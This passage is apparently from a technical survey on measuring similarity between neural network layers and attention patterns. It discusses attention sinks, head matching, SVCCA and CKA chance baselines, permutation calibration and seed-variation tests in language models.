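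In general, if both heads give the first token the same weight s, the divergence is (1 − s) times what it would be without that token. Real heads often give the first token a large weight regardless of its meaning, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. On ordinary text, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL met this standard, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the start token on a typical prompt. If two models both gave that token exactly 80% at every position, their divergence could not exceed 0.139, even if the rest of their attention did not overlap at all.

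The usual explanation for attention sinks starts with the softmax, which turns a head's raw scores into weights that sum to one. The head must therefore put its weight somewhere, even when no token is useful to it. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one, models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks. The first token is a convenient place for unneeded weight because heads take little information from it. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The vector this head passes on is largest for the apostrophe and smallest for the start token, so attending to the start token barely changes the representation.

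This suggests removing the first token before comparing models. Gao and colleagues did so for a different reason, because they also compared attention with human eye movements and human readers never saw the start token. However, removing it can exaggerate tiny differences. If a head puts 0.999 of its attention on the sink, only 0.001 is left for the other tokens, and rescaling multiplies this remainder by a thousand. Two effectively idle heads could then reach the maximum divergence because of differences too small to matter.

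Removal also discards differences in the sink itself, which training can affect. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, raising the weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training, from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%. Sinks disappeared when the models had too little training data, and the sink's position depended on the data distribution and the training objective. If a news model gives the first token 0.9, a fiction model gives it 0.6, and both divide the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is 0.063 with the first token and zero without it. The sink may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that it encodes global information that shapes a model's output, and therefore treats it as a possible place to intervene.

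It is better to report both versions, or to split the divergence into two parts. One part compares how much weight each model gives the first token. The other compares how the models distribute the rest, multiplied by the average size of that rest. The two parts add up to the full divergence. (If the models give the first token different weights, the second part needs a version of the formula that weights the two models unequally.)

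Whichever version one uses, the first token should stay in the model's input, and its column should be removed only from the attention table after the model has run. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model's representations when the start token was missing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that removing the token can substantially degrade models that have learned to rely on it.

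Some designs let a head assign surplus attention to something other than a token. For example, adding a constant to the softmax's denominator lets all of a head's weights approach zero. The weights on the actual tokens then sum to less than one, so the missing share has to be added as an extra column before computing the divergence. These designs may not remove the original sink. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learnable sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

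### The same heads in a different order

Suppose two models each have two heads in a layer. At some position, head 1 of the first model attends only to "The" and head 2 only to "froze". The second model has the same two heads in the opposite order. If we compare heads by number, both pairs have a divergence of 0.693, the largest possible value, and so does the average, even though the two layers do the same thing.

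The order is arbitrary because, as Li and Shen show, a layer's output is a sum over its heads:

output = A₁T₁ + A₂T₂ + … + AₕTₕ

Aᵢ is head i's attention table, with one row per position. Tᵢ is the head's value matrix, with one value vector per token as its rows. A value vector is what the head would write to the residual stream if it gave that token all its attention, so here it includes the head's output weights. Reordering the heads within a layer only reorders the terms of the sum. Heads in different layers can't be reordered this way, because the later layer works on the earlier one's output.

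A head's raw attention scores come from multiplying a query vector for the token doing the reading by a key vector for each token it can read. One can multiply a head's query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in its key weights, and the same is possible for the two sets of weights behind the value matrix. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves a converse, that two attention layers compute the same function on all inputs only if they differ by such changes and a reordering of heads. The proof requires certain weight products to have full rank and no two heads in a layer to have the same query-key product, conditions that randomly initialized layers normally meet. Since the changes to the weights leave every attention weight as it was, two layers with the same function must have the same attention tables, though possibly with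 the heads in a different order. Matching up the heads is therefore enough to give such layers a divergence of zero.

Head matching pairs each head in one model with the most similar head in the other. Bali and colleagues average the cosine similarity of two heads' attention tables over prompts and choose the partner with the highest average, but the same procedure works with the lowest divergence. Several heads may match the same partner. A one-to-one assignment avoids this by choosing the pairing of all heads with the lowest total divergence.

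The other remedy is to average a layer's heads into one distribution before comparing the models, as Gao and colleagues do. The order of the heads then has no effect. Here are the results for three invented pairs of layers with two heads each:

| Model 1's heads attend to | Model 2's heads attend to | By number | Best match for model 1's heads | One-to-one | Heads averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
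| The / froze | froze / The | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The / froze | both split evenly between the two | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0 |
| The / The | The / froze | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.216 |

In the second row, the first model has two specialized heads and the second has two identical ones, but averaging removes this difference. The divergence between averaged heads can never exceed the mean divergence over paired heads, however the heads are paired. In the coin-flip reading, this is because comparing paired heads reveals both the token and the pair it came from, while averaging reveals only the token. The token alone can't give more information about which model produced it than the token and the pair together. A high divergence between averaged heads is therefore good evidence that the individual heads differ, but a low one may only mean that the differences cancelled out.

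The third row shows a weakness of best matching. Each of the first model's heads has a match with identical attention, so the divergence is zero, even though the second model has a head that the first one lacks. Matching from the second model's heads instead gives 0.347. But one-to-one matching can be too strict. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be split into two with the same attention, each contributing part of the original output. If only one model has such a split, one-to-one matching pairs the spare half with a head it doesn't resemble. Tran and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, because the two halves have the same query-key product.

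Matching also lowers the divergence between unrelated heads, since it selects the best of many candidates. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, similarity rose slightly, which they attribute to the larger pool. A simple precaution is to match heads on half of the probe set and measure the divergence on the other half. Li and Shen's method matches heads by their weights, so it needs no probe set. It first rotates one model's residual stream to fit the other's, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the smallest differences in the query-key and value-output products. However, it may miss heads that produce similar attention patterns with different weights.

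Some comparisons don't require matching heads first. Hao and colleagues compared BERT before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), during which each head keeps its number. *RealFormer* (He, Ravula and colleagues, 2020) compared same-numbered heads in adjacent layers of one model. Its design adds each head's raw attention scores to those of the same-numbered head in the next layer. The divergences between these pairs were much lower than in an ordinary transformer, which supports the paper's claim that heads build on their predecessors. This is weaker evidence that the layers as a whole are more alike, because nothing in an ordinary transformer's design puts similar heads under the same number.

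### Different attention with the same output

Now suppose that the head at "overnight" has the same value vector for "river" and "froze". The vectors might be:

| | The | river | froze | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

With the attention weights P from the first example, the head's output is 0.10 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (2, 1) + 0.50 × (2, 1) + 0.15 × (1, 0) = (1.65, 0.85). The weights Q give the same output, because they only divide attention differently between the second and third tokens, which have the same value vector. The divergence is 0.042, but the change has no effect on the rest of the network. If P put all the attention on the second token and Q put it all on the third, the divergence would be 0.693 and the output would be (2, 1) in both cases.

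The value vectors don't have to be equal for this to happen. The general condition is that the change in the weights, multiplied by the value matrix, is zero:

(A′ − A) T = 0

For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, a head can move 0.2 of its attention weight from the middle token to the other two, 0.1 to each. The output changes by 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) shows that for long texts, a head's attention weights can always change without affecting its output. The head's value vectors have d dimensions (64 in BERT), so if a text has n tokens and n is greater than d, some value vectors must be weighted sums of others. At least n − d independent changes to the weights then leave the output the same. The new weights must still sum to one, which can rule out one of these changes, so at least n − d − 1 remain.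 The weights must also stay positive, but softmax makes them all positive to begin with, so these changes are allowed if they are small enough. For a 128-token text in BERT, attention can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

The proof does not show how often trained models differ in this way. It varies the weights freely, whereas a head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a related objection to Jain and Wallace, who had searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction on a particular text. That search treated the weights as free numbers, separate from the network that computes them. When Wiegreffe and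 Pinter trained complete models to attend differently while making similar predictions, they still found alternatives, but less extreme ones. Their models were recurrent networks, so the alternatives may be more or less extreme in transformers. Tran and colleagues' theorem is compatible with both results because it concerns layers that agree on every possible input, whereas Brunner and colleagues hold one input fixed.

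A natural remedy is to remove the part of the attention that has no effect, leaving what Brunner and colleagues call effective attention. In BERT, effective attention correlated less with the raw weights as texts grew longer than 64 tokens, and it lacked the raw weights' peak of attention to the separator token in the middle layers. But effective attention can contain negative weights, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is defined only for distributions, can't always be applied to it. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose a modified projection whose rows also sum to one, and offer a proof that its weights are never negative.

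A small example shows that the proof is wrong. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1, and a head gives them the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Naim and Asher's projection replaces these weights with about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The new weights sum to one and give the same output, 0.97, but the last one is negative. The projection therefore doesn't always produce the probability distributions that the divergence requires.

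In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) take the simpler approach of measuring each token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the norm (length) of its value vector. When BERT processed Wikipedia text, the separator token received large weights but contributed little, because the heads that attended to it most tended to give it short value vectors. The correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

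They also found that more frequent words had shorter value vectors in BERT, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its norm, but frequency had almost no correlation with attention. News and fiction differ in which words are common. If other models behave like BERT, some of the effect of that difference in training data may appear in the norms but not in the attention weights.

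One way to use norms in a comparison is to rescale each row of contributions to sum to one and compute the divergence as before. In the example with 0.9 on the first token, suppose the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others. The contributions are then 0.09 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.47 and 0.53. The divergence is 0.365, between the 0.069 for the raw weights and the 0.693 without the first token. Unlike removal, this method doesn't require deciding which tokens count as sinks. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the result, since rotation preserves length. But the method doesn't solve the problem of equal value vectors, because "river" and "froze" have vectors of the same length and the measure still treats them as different tokens.

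### How prompt length affects the average

Most current language models use a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so any two models have zero divergence there. This zero lowers the average, especially for short prompts. If two models diverge by 0.2 at all later positions, the average is 0.16 for a five-token prompt and 0.196 for a fifty-token prompt. Leaving the first position out of the average corrects this. BERT doesn't have this problem because it has no causal mask.

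Later positions are harder to correct for because attention can differ over more tokens. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly. Their divergence is 0.216 over two tokens, 0.526 over ten and 0.644 over fifty, although neither head has changed its behaviour. Bali and colleagues found that the similarity of attention between runs fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They suggest that longer prompts make the interactions between tokens more variable, but the mask and the longer rows alone should cause some decline.

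According to Brunner and colleagues' result, longer texts allow more changes in attention that don't affect a head's output. The weight on the sink also varies with length, which is why Gu and colleagues fixed their inputs at 64 tokens. If a news model and a fiction model diverge more on news articles than on dialogue, the cause might be that the news passages are longer. Cutting all passages to the same length, or comparing the divergence position by position, would help rule this out.

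### Differences that only one of the two measures detects

Attention divergence can detect changes in strength that SVCCA ignores. Suppose that at every position after the first, a head in the news model splits its attention evenly between the first token, whose value vector is zero, and one other token. An otherwise identical head in the fiction model gives the first token 0.8 of its attention and the other token 0.2. The fiction head's output is then 0.4 times the news head's at every position. SVCCA ignores uniform rescaling, so it gives the two outputs a score of 1, but the attention divergence is 0.051 at each position after the first. The divergence can also detect when heads read different tokens but produce similar outputs. For example, if a name occurs twice in a passage, two models might take the same information from different mentions and end up with nearly the same activations.

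Two heads with identical attention have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of zero even if their value vectors have nothing in common. He and colleagues make this point about heads in adjacent layers, and it also applies to heads in different models. For example, a news model and a fiction model might both attend from "overnight" to "froze", but one might extract the verb's tense and the other its connection with weather. The divergence also misses the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, unless their effects change the attention in a later layer. SVCCA on the layer's output can detect differences in what the heads pass on and in what the feed-forward blocks do, if those differences amount to more than an invertible linear change.

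If the attention divergence and the SVCCA score are both high, the models may be getting similar information from different tokens, or their attention may differ only on tokens that contribute little. Weighting the attention by value norms helps to distinguish these cases, because the divergence should stay high in the first and fall in the second.

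## Tests in which the right answer is known

The formulas for SVCCA and its relatives show what each measure ignores, but not how well it works on real layers. Researchers test this with comparisons whose right answer they know in advance. Unrelated layers should have a similarity of zero. A layer should look more like the same layer in another run than like a different layer. A distance should grow when a change damages a network, but stay small when the change does no harm. No measure does well on every test, and SVCCA's results depend heavily on the number of rows and the kind of network.

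### What unrelated layers score

Suppose two layers are unrelated, and SVCCA keeps k directions from one and l from the other on a probe set of n rows. The mean squared canonical correlation then averages p/(n − 1) rather than zero, where p is the larger of k and l.

1. Take one pattern u kept from the first layer and one pattern w kept from the second. Each has n entries that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one, so their correlation is u₁w₁ + … + uₙwₙ. Because the layers are unrelated, every reordering of w's entries is equally likely.
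2. Averaged over all reorderings, the square of an entry of w is 1/n, and the product of two different entries is −1/(n(n − 1)). The products uᵢuⱼ with i ≠ j add up to −1. The squared correlation therefore averages 1/n + 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1).
3. The matrix M = UᵀW contains k × l such correlations, so its squared Frobenius norm averages kl/(n − 1). Dividing by the smaller of k and l leaves p/(n − 1).

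With 1,000 rows and 100 directions kept in each layer, the mean squared correlation between unrelated layers is 100/999, or about 0.10. A typical canonical correlation is therefore near √0.10, or about 0.3. The usual SVCCA score, which uses the unsquared correlations, is about 0.27 for large random matrices. If each layer keeps half as many directions as there are rows, the mean squared correlation rises to 0.50 and the SVCCA score to about 0.64. Without a baseline, a reader might easily mistake 0.64 for substantial agreement.

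The baseline depends on the larger of the two numbers of directions kept, which can distort a comparison of training data. Suppose the news models each keep 100 directions and the fiction models each keep 200, again with 1,000 rows. Two unrelated news layers would have a mean squared correlation of 0.10, but a news layer and an unrelated fiction layer would have 0.20, so the mixed pair would look more similar by chance alone.

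This formula fits simulations by Gröger and colleagues, although it seems to conflict with one of their statements. They derive a chance baseline for CKA that grows with d/n, where d is the layer's width and n the number of rows, and add that scores based on canonical correlations don't follow it. In their simulations, SVCCA hardly changed with width because it kept a fixed, small number of directions, so p stayed the same. The mean canonical correlation peaked when the width reached n, then fell, because beyond that point all n − 1 available correlations equal 1 and their sum is divided by a growing width. SVCCA with the 99% variance rule may keep more directions in a wider layer, so its chance score can still rise with width.

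CKA has a larger problem with unrelated layers. For noise with equal variance in all d directions, its expected value over n rows is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.80 on 1,000 rows. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the score by an amount that varies between layers.

### Estimating the baseline by shuffling

Since the baseline depends on the measure, the truncation rule and the shape of the data, estimating it is safer than calculating it. Gröger and colleagues do so with a permutation test:

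1. Compute the observed score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second activation matrix, leave the first alone, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the observed one, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score typical of unrelated layers becomes 0. For example, if the news and fiction models score 0.60 and the threshold is 0.32, the calibrated score is 0.28/0.68 = 0.41. The p-value is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. With 500 shuffles, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/501, or about 0.002.

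Gröger and colleagues tested the method on independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns. The raw scores of most measures were well above zero, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false alarm rate was no more than 5%, as intended, and the method still detected shared signals that were strong enough. It also worked on heavy-tailed noise, which matters because activations rarely follow a bell curve.

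The attention divergence needs a chance baseline too, since two unrelated heads may have a low divergence just because both attend mainly to the first token. One could compare the first model's attention on one prompt with the second model's attention on a different prompt of the same length. This divergence would usually be far below the maximum of 0.693, because much of a head's attention depends on position rather than content. If the divergence is just as high when both models get the same prompt, it is no evidence that their attention depends on content in similar ways.

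### Taking the best of many layer pairs

When researchers don't know which layers of two models correspond, they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs. If the scores produced by chance were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 576 would be about three standard deviations above their mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual increase is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

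Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, then compute every pair's score and keep the maximum. They do this a few hundred times and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled ones. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum isn't enough. In simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum still rose with depth when pairs were corrected separately, but not when the maximum itself was corrected.

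This correction changed the evidence for a prominent claim. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve, even when one network processes text and the other images. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's ability, before and after calibration:

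| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap between each input's 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two layers after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The trend also disappeared for SVCCA, in a smaller comparison limited to one family of image models. The version of CKA in the second row already corrects for width, so its original trend probably came mostly from searching more layers in deeper models.

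All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance after calibration, but for the measures that use the whole geometry, much of the apparent growth in similarity came from the models' size. Gröger and colleagues write that this convergence "largely disappears", which is a little strong for linear CKA, whose correlation with ability is still 0.45. They also find that models increasingly agree on which inputs are near neighbours, though not on the distances between them.

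When two models have the same design, width and depth can't explain such a trend because they don't vary. But a study still needs the correction if it picks the best-matching layers or the layer where two data conditions differ most.

### Tokens from one sentence are not independent rows

Shuffling individual rows is valid only if the rows are interchangeable when the two layers are unrelated. Rows that represent tokens aren't interchangeable, because tokens in the same sentence share a topic, a style and much of their context.

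In an extreme case, a layer gives every token of a sentence the same activations. With 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, the matrix then has 1,000 rows, but only 50 of them are distinct. If each model keeps 10 directions, the correct baseline for the mean squared correlation is 10/49, or 0.20. Shuffling the tokens individually would give a baseline of 10/999, or 0.01, so two unrelated models could look significantly similar.

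Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve such groupings. With text, one can cut all passages to the same length and shuffle whole passages, keeping the tokens of each in order. A token at position 7 in one model then always lines up with a token at position 7 in the other, so any similarity that comes only from position becomes part of the baseline. This makes the test stricter, which is appropriate for measuring whether the models agree about content. Shuffling tokens only within their own passages would test the narrower question of whether the models agree on anything beyond each passage's overall topic and style.

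The number of rows is a more obvious problem when researchers apply SVCCA to summaries of attention. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study how Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a 24-layer language model, handles 400 short causal chains in Chinese and English, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads". For each layer, they measure how much attention goes to the cause, the intermediate effect and the final effect, and add SVCCA to this analysis.

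If SVCCA keeps all three directions, two tables with 24 layers as rows and three attention values as columns have a chance baseline of 3/23, or 0.13, and a typical correlation between unrelated tables would be about 0.36. These figures assume that the layers are independent, but attention usually changes gradually from one layer to the next. If the 24 layers contained only as much information as eight independent ones, the baseline would be 3/7, or 0.43, and a typical correlation 0.65. Averaging over more sentences would make the attention values more precise but would not add rows. A high SVCCA score from such a small table is therefore weak evidence that a model processes two languages alike, unless the score clearly exceeds a baseline that accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers.

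### Finding the same layer in another run

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require an absolute scale of similarity. They took pairs of networks with the same design but different random initial weights. For a given layer of the first network, they looked for the most similar layer of the second. With a good similarity measure, this should be the layer at the same depth.

They ran the test on ten small image networks, leaving out the final output layer, and on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The encoders had 12 sublayers each, and the researchers took activations at four different points within a sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with the range over those four points for the transformers:

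| Measure | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

Guessing would be right about 11% of the time for the image networks, which have nine layers to choose from, and 8% of the time for the transformers. On image networks, SVCCA did about as well as guessing, even when its truncation threshold was changed, while CKA was almost perfect. This result did much to establish CKA as the better measure, but the two performed about equally well on transformers.

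The chance baseline may explain part of the contrast. If activations at each position in the image count as separate neurons, the image networks' first layers had 16,384 neurons and some later ones had 2,304. On the 50,000 training images, unrelated layers would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33 when one of them has 16,384 neurons, but only 0.05 when both have 2,304. A later layer could therefore appear to match an early layer of the other network just because the early layer is large. In the transformers, all layers had the same width and there were far more rows than neurons, so the chance baseline was low and about the same for every layer.

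SVCCA's failure on image networks is therefore weak evidence against using it to compare language models of equal width on a large probe set. Passing the test also shows only a little about a method, because the correct layer just has to score higher than the other layers in the second network, and its score could still be low.

### Changing the seed and deleting components

A stricter test compares a change of seed with other changes to the same model. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt did this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), using BERT-base models trained from different seeds. They tested projection-weighted CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, but not SVCCA.

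They measured the distance from a layer of one model to every layer of that model and of a second model trained with a different seed, and averaged the results over five such pairs. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own model. By this measure, changing the seed made a bigger difference than moving to the opposite end of the network. CKA gave the more intuitive result that layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell between the two, since layers of one model had to be four or five apart before the distance between them exceeded the effect of the seed.

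This doesn't contradict the good matching results for projection-weighted CCA on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues compared each layer only with the layers of another network. Layer 7 of one network can be closer to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer there, even if every layer of its own network is closer still. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise, particularly in directions with little variance, whereas layers of one network tend to preserve these directions. Canonical correlations may then give these directions too much weight. The design of transformers would help to preserve them, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

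If changing only the seed produces a large distance between models, a study comparing training data can detect an effect of the data only if that effect is large or the study includes many runs. The measure may be correctly detecting that two runs differ in many small directions, but those differences make an effect of the data harder to see.

In their second test, Ding and colleagues checked for the opposite failure, overlooking real damage. They took BERT's 768-dimensional last layer and deleted its principal components (the singular directions of the centred activations), starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what was left to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two seeds.

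| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the layer had lost more than half of its useful information about sentiment before CKA changed by more than it would with a new seed. This follows from CKA's formula. If we delete directions from a layer and compare the result with the original, CKA equals the square root of the remaining directions' share of the sum of *squared* variances. In the invented layer A from the worked example, one neuron had 90% of the variance and the other 10%. Deleting the second leaves a CKA of √(0.81/0.82), or 0.994, even if the next layer relied on that neuron.

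SVCCA would do even worse on this test. If it averages over the smaller number of directions kept, its score would stay at 1 no matter how many components were missing.

### Does the distance follow behaviour?

Both of those tests rest on intuitions about what should count as a large difference. Ding and colleagues therefore also checked whether distances track differences in performance. They took the most accurate model or layer in a collection as a reference, measured every other member's distance from it and gap in accuracy, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the members by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy gap.

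| What varied in the BERT models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | question-answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
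| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the first three rows, as in the earlier tests, projection-weighted CCA does worst when depth matters, and CKA does worst when components are missing. Procrustes distance is always close to the best measure.

The fourth row concerns 100 copies of one pretrained BERT that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on harder sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances between copies correlated moderately with these differences in accuracy, even though Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences. Projection-weighted CCA, the measure most sensitive to the seed in the first test, had the highest correlation. A seed baseline can therefore include real differences in behaviour as well as noise, though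 the training data did not cause those differences.

When the pretraining seed also varied, the correlations almost vanished. This setting is closer to comparing models trained from scratch, so the result suggests that a large internal distance is a poor guide to how two such models differ on any one task. Ding and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weaker because the models' accuracies varied less than in the fourth row, or because variation from both stages of training is harder for a measure to handle. They also note that no measure should be expected to track one kind of behaviour perfectly, because two layers can differ in many other ways.

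### A benchmark with known differences in training data

In *ReSi*, the widest comparison of this kind, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) put 24 similarity measures through six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. In the first test, models with closer accuracy should be more similar, and in the second, models whose individual predictions agree more should be. In the third, layers further apart within a network should be less similar. In the remaining three, models trained on the same version of a dataset should be more similar to each other than to models trained on an altered version.

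No measure did best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. SVCCA didn't stand out in any of the three, and measures based on canonical correlation generally did worse than those that compare distances or neighbours. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation.

Their detailed results for BERT are less one-sided. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned BERT models to classify film reviews, starting from the separately pretrained runs that Sellam and colleagues released. They altered the training data in three ways:

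- They replaced 75% or 100% of the labels with random ones.
- They put a special token in front of each review that gave away the right answer, always or most of the time. In the comparison group, the token was no better than always guessing the more common answer.
- They replaced, deleted, swapped and inserted words throughout the reviews.

Each data condition had five models. The score in the table below is 1 if every pair of models from the same condition is more similar than every pair from different conditions. Ranking the pairs at random would give a score about equal to the share of pairs that come from the same condition, shown in the second column.

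| Change to training data | Random ranking | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Token that gives away the answer | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Altered words | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

SVCCA and CKA perform about equally here, and neither separates the groups well, although the changes to the data were drastic. For random labels, the difference was detectable, since a measure that rotates one layer to fit the other and then compares each input's two vectors scored 0.99. For the revealing token, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. A low SVCCA distance between two data conditions is therefore weak evidence that the data made no difference.

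On the other tests with the same BERT models, SVCCA's distances correlated with differences in predictions about as strongly as CKA's did (0.47 and 0.48). CKA was much better at recovering the order of the layers, where it scored 0.96 against SVCCA's 0.64.

The poor results for projection-weighted CCA may be due more to the probe set than to the measure. Klabunde and colleagues used one row per review and drew on a validation set of 872 reviews, while a BERT layer has 768 neurons. Without truncation, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations must then equal 1, and the chance baseline for the mean squared correlation is 768/871, or 0.88. This leaves little room for scores to differ between data conditions. The benchmark's tests on training data also used only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers or for larger probe sets with one row per token.

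### How one token can change CKA

CKA isn't a safe default despite its good results, because width inflates its value on a small probe set, even when the layers really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a fixed part of their signal and the number of rows stays the same, their CKA approaches 1 as they grow wider. For example, two noisy layers whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data would score about 0.85 with 4,096 neurons and 1,000 rows, compared with 0.80 for unrelated noise. A bias-corrected version of CKA removes most of this inflation, and calibration by shuffling gives nearly the same results.

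Davari, Horoi and colleagues raise a different objection in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* (2022). They argue that CKA can be manipulated, because its value can change a great deal while the network's behaviour hardly changes.

A layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, run on 1,000 tokens, has a CKA of 1 with an exact copy of itself. Moving the copy's activations for one token in the direction of one neuron, by ten times the typical length of a token's activation vector, lowers CKA to about 0.68. Moving them by twenty times that length lowers it to about 0.25, although the activations for the other 999 tokens are unchanged. If the next layer ignores that neuron for tokens so far out, even the moved token produces the same output.

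CKA adds up squared products of activations, so one token with very large activations can outweigh all the others. Moving one token far enough in both of two unrelated layers therefore brings their CKA close to 1. Such outliers occur without manipulation if a network gives a few tokens, such as the first token of a text, unusually large activations.

This change affects SVCCA less because SVCCA ignores the size of the directions it keeps. In the same example, its score stays at 0.98 or higher after either move. But if the token moves by more than about 310 times the typical length, its direction holds over 99% of the copy's variance, so the variance rule discards everything else and the score drops to about 0.3. With either measure, recomputing the score without the few longest rows is a useful check, because a sharp change means the score depends on those tokens and not on the layer as a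 whole.

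## Models trained repeatedly on the same data

Training the same architecture on the same data with several seeds directly measures the seed baseline, which is how much models differ because of the seed alone. Ding and colleagues compared a few pairs of BERT runs and found that changing the seed can make a larger difference than moving to a layer at the other end of the network. Larger collections of runs show which parts of a transformer vary most and how much the variation depends on training settings, model size and the stage of training.

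### Early tests on recurrent networks

The first such tests on attention came out of a dispute about whether a model's attention weights show which words caused its answer, as was commonly assumed in 2019. Jain and Wallace reasoned that reading the weights this way is misleading if very different weights would give the same answer. For each text, they searched a trained recurrent network with a single attention layer for the weights with the highest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original ones, allowing the predicted probability to change by at most 0.01. For many texts, the divergence was close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste" and the alternative fell mainly on "was", with the same prediction.

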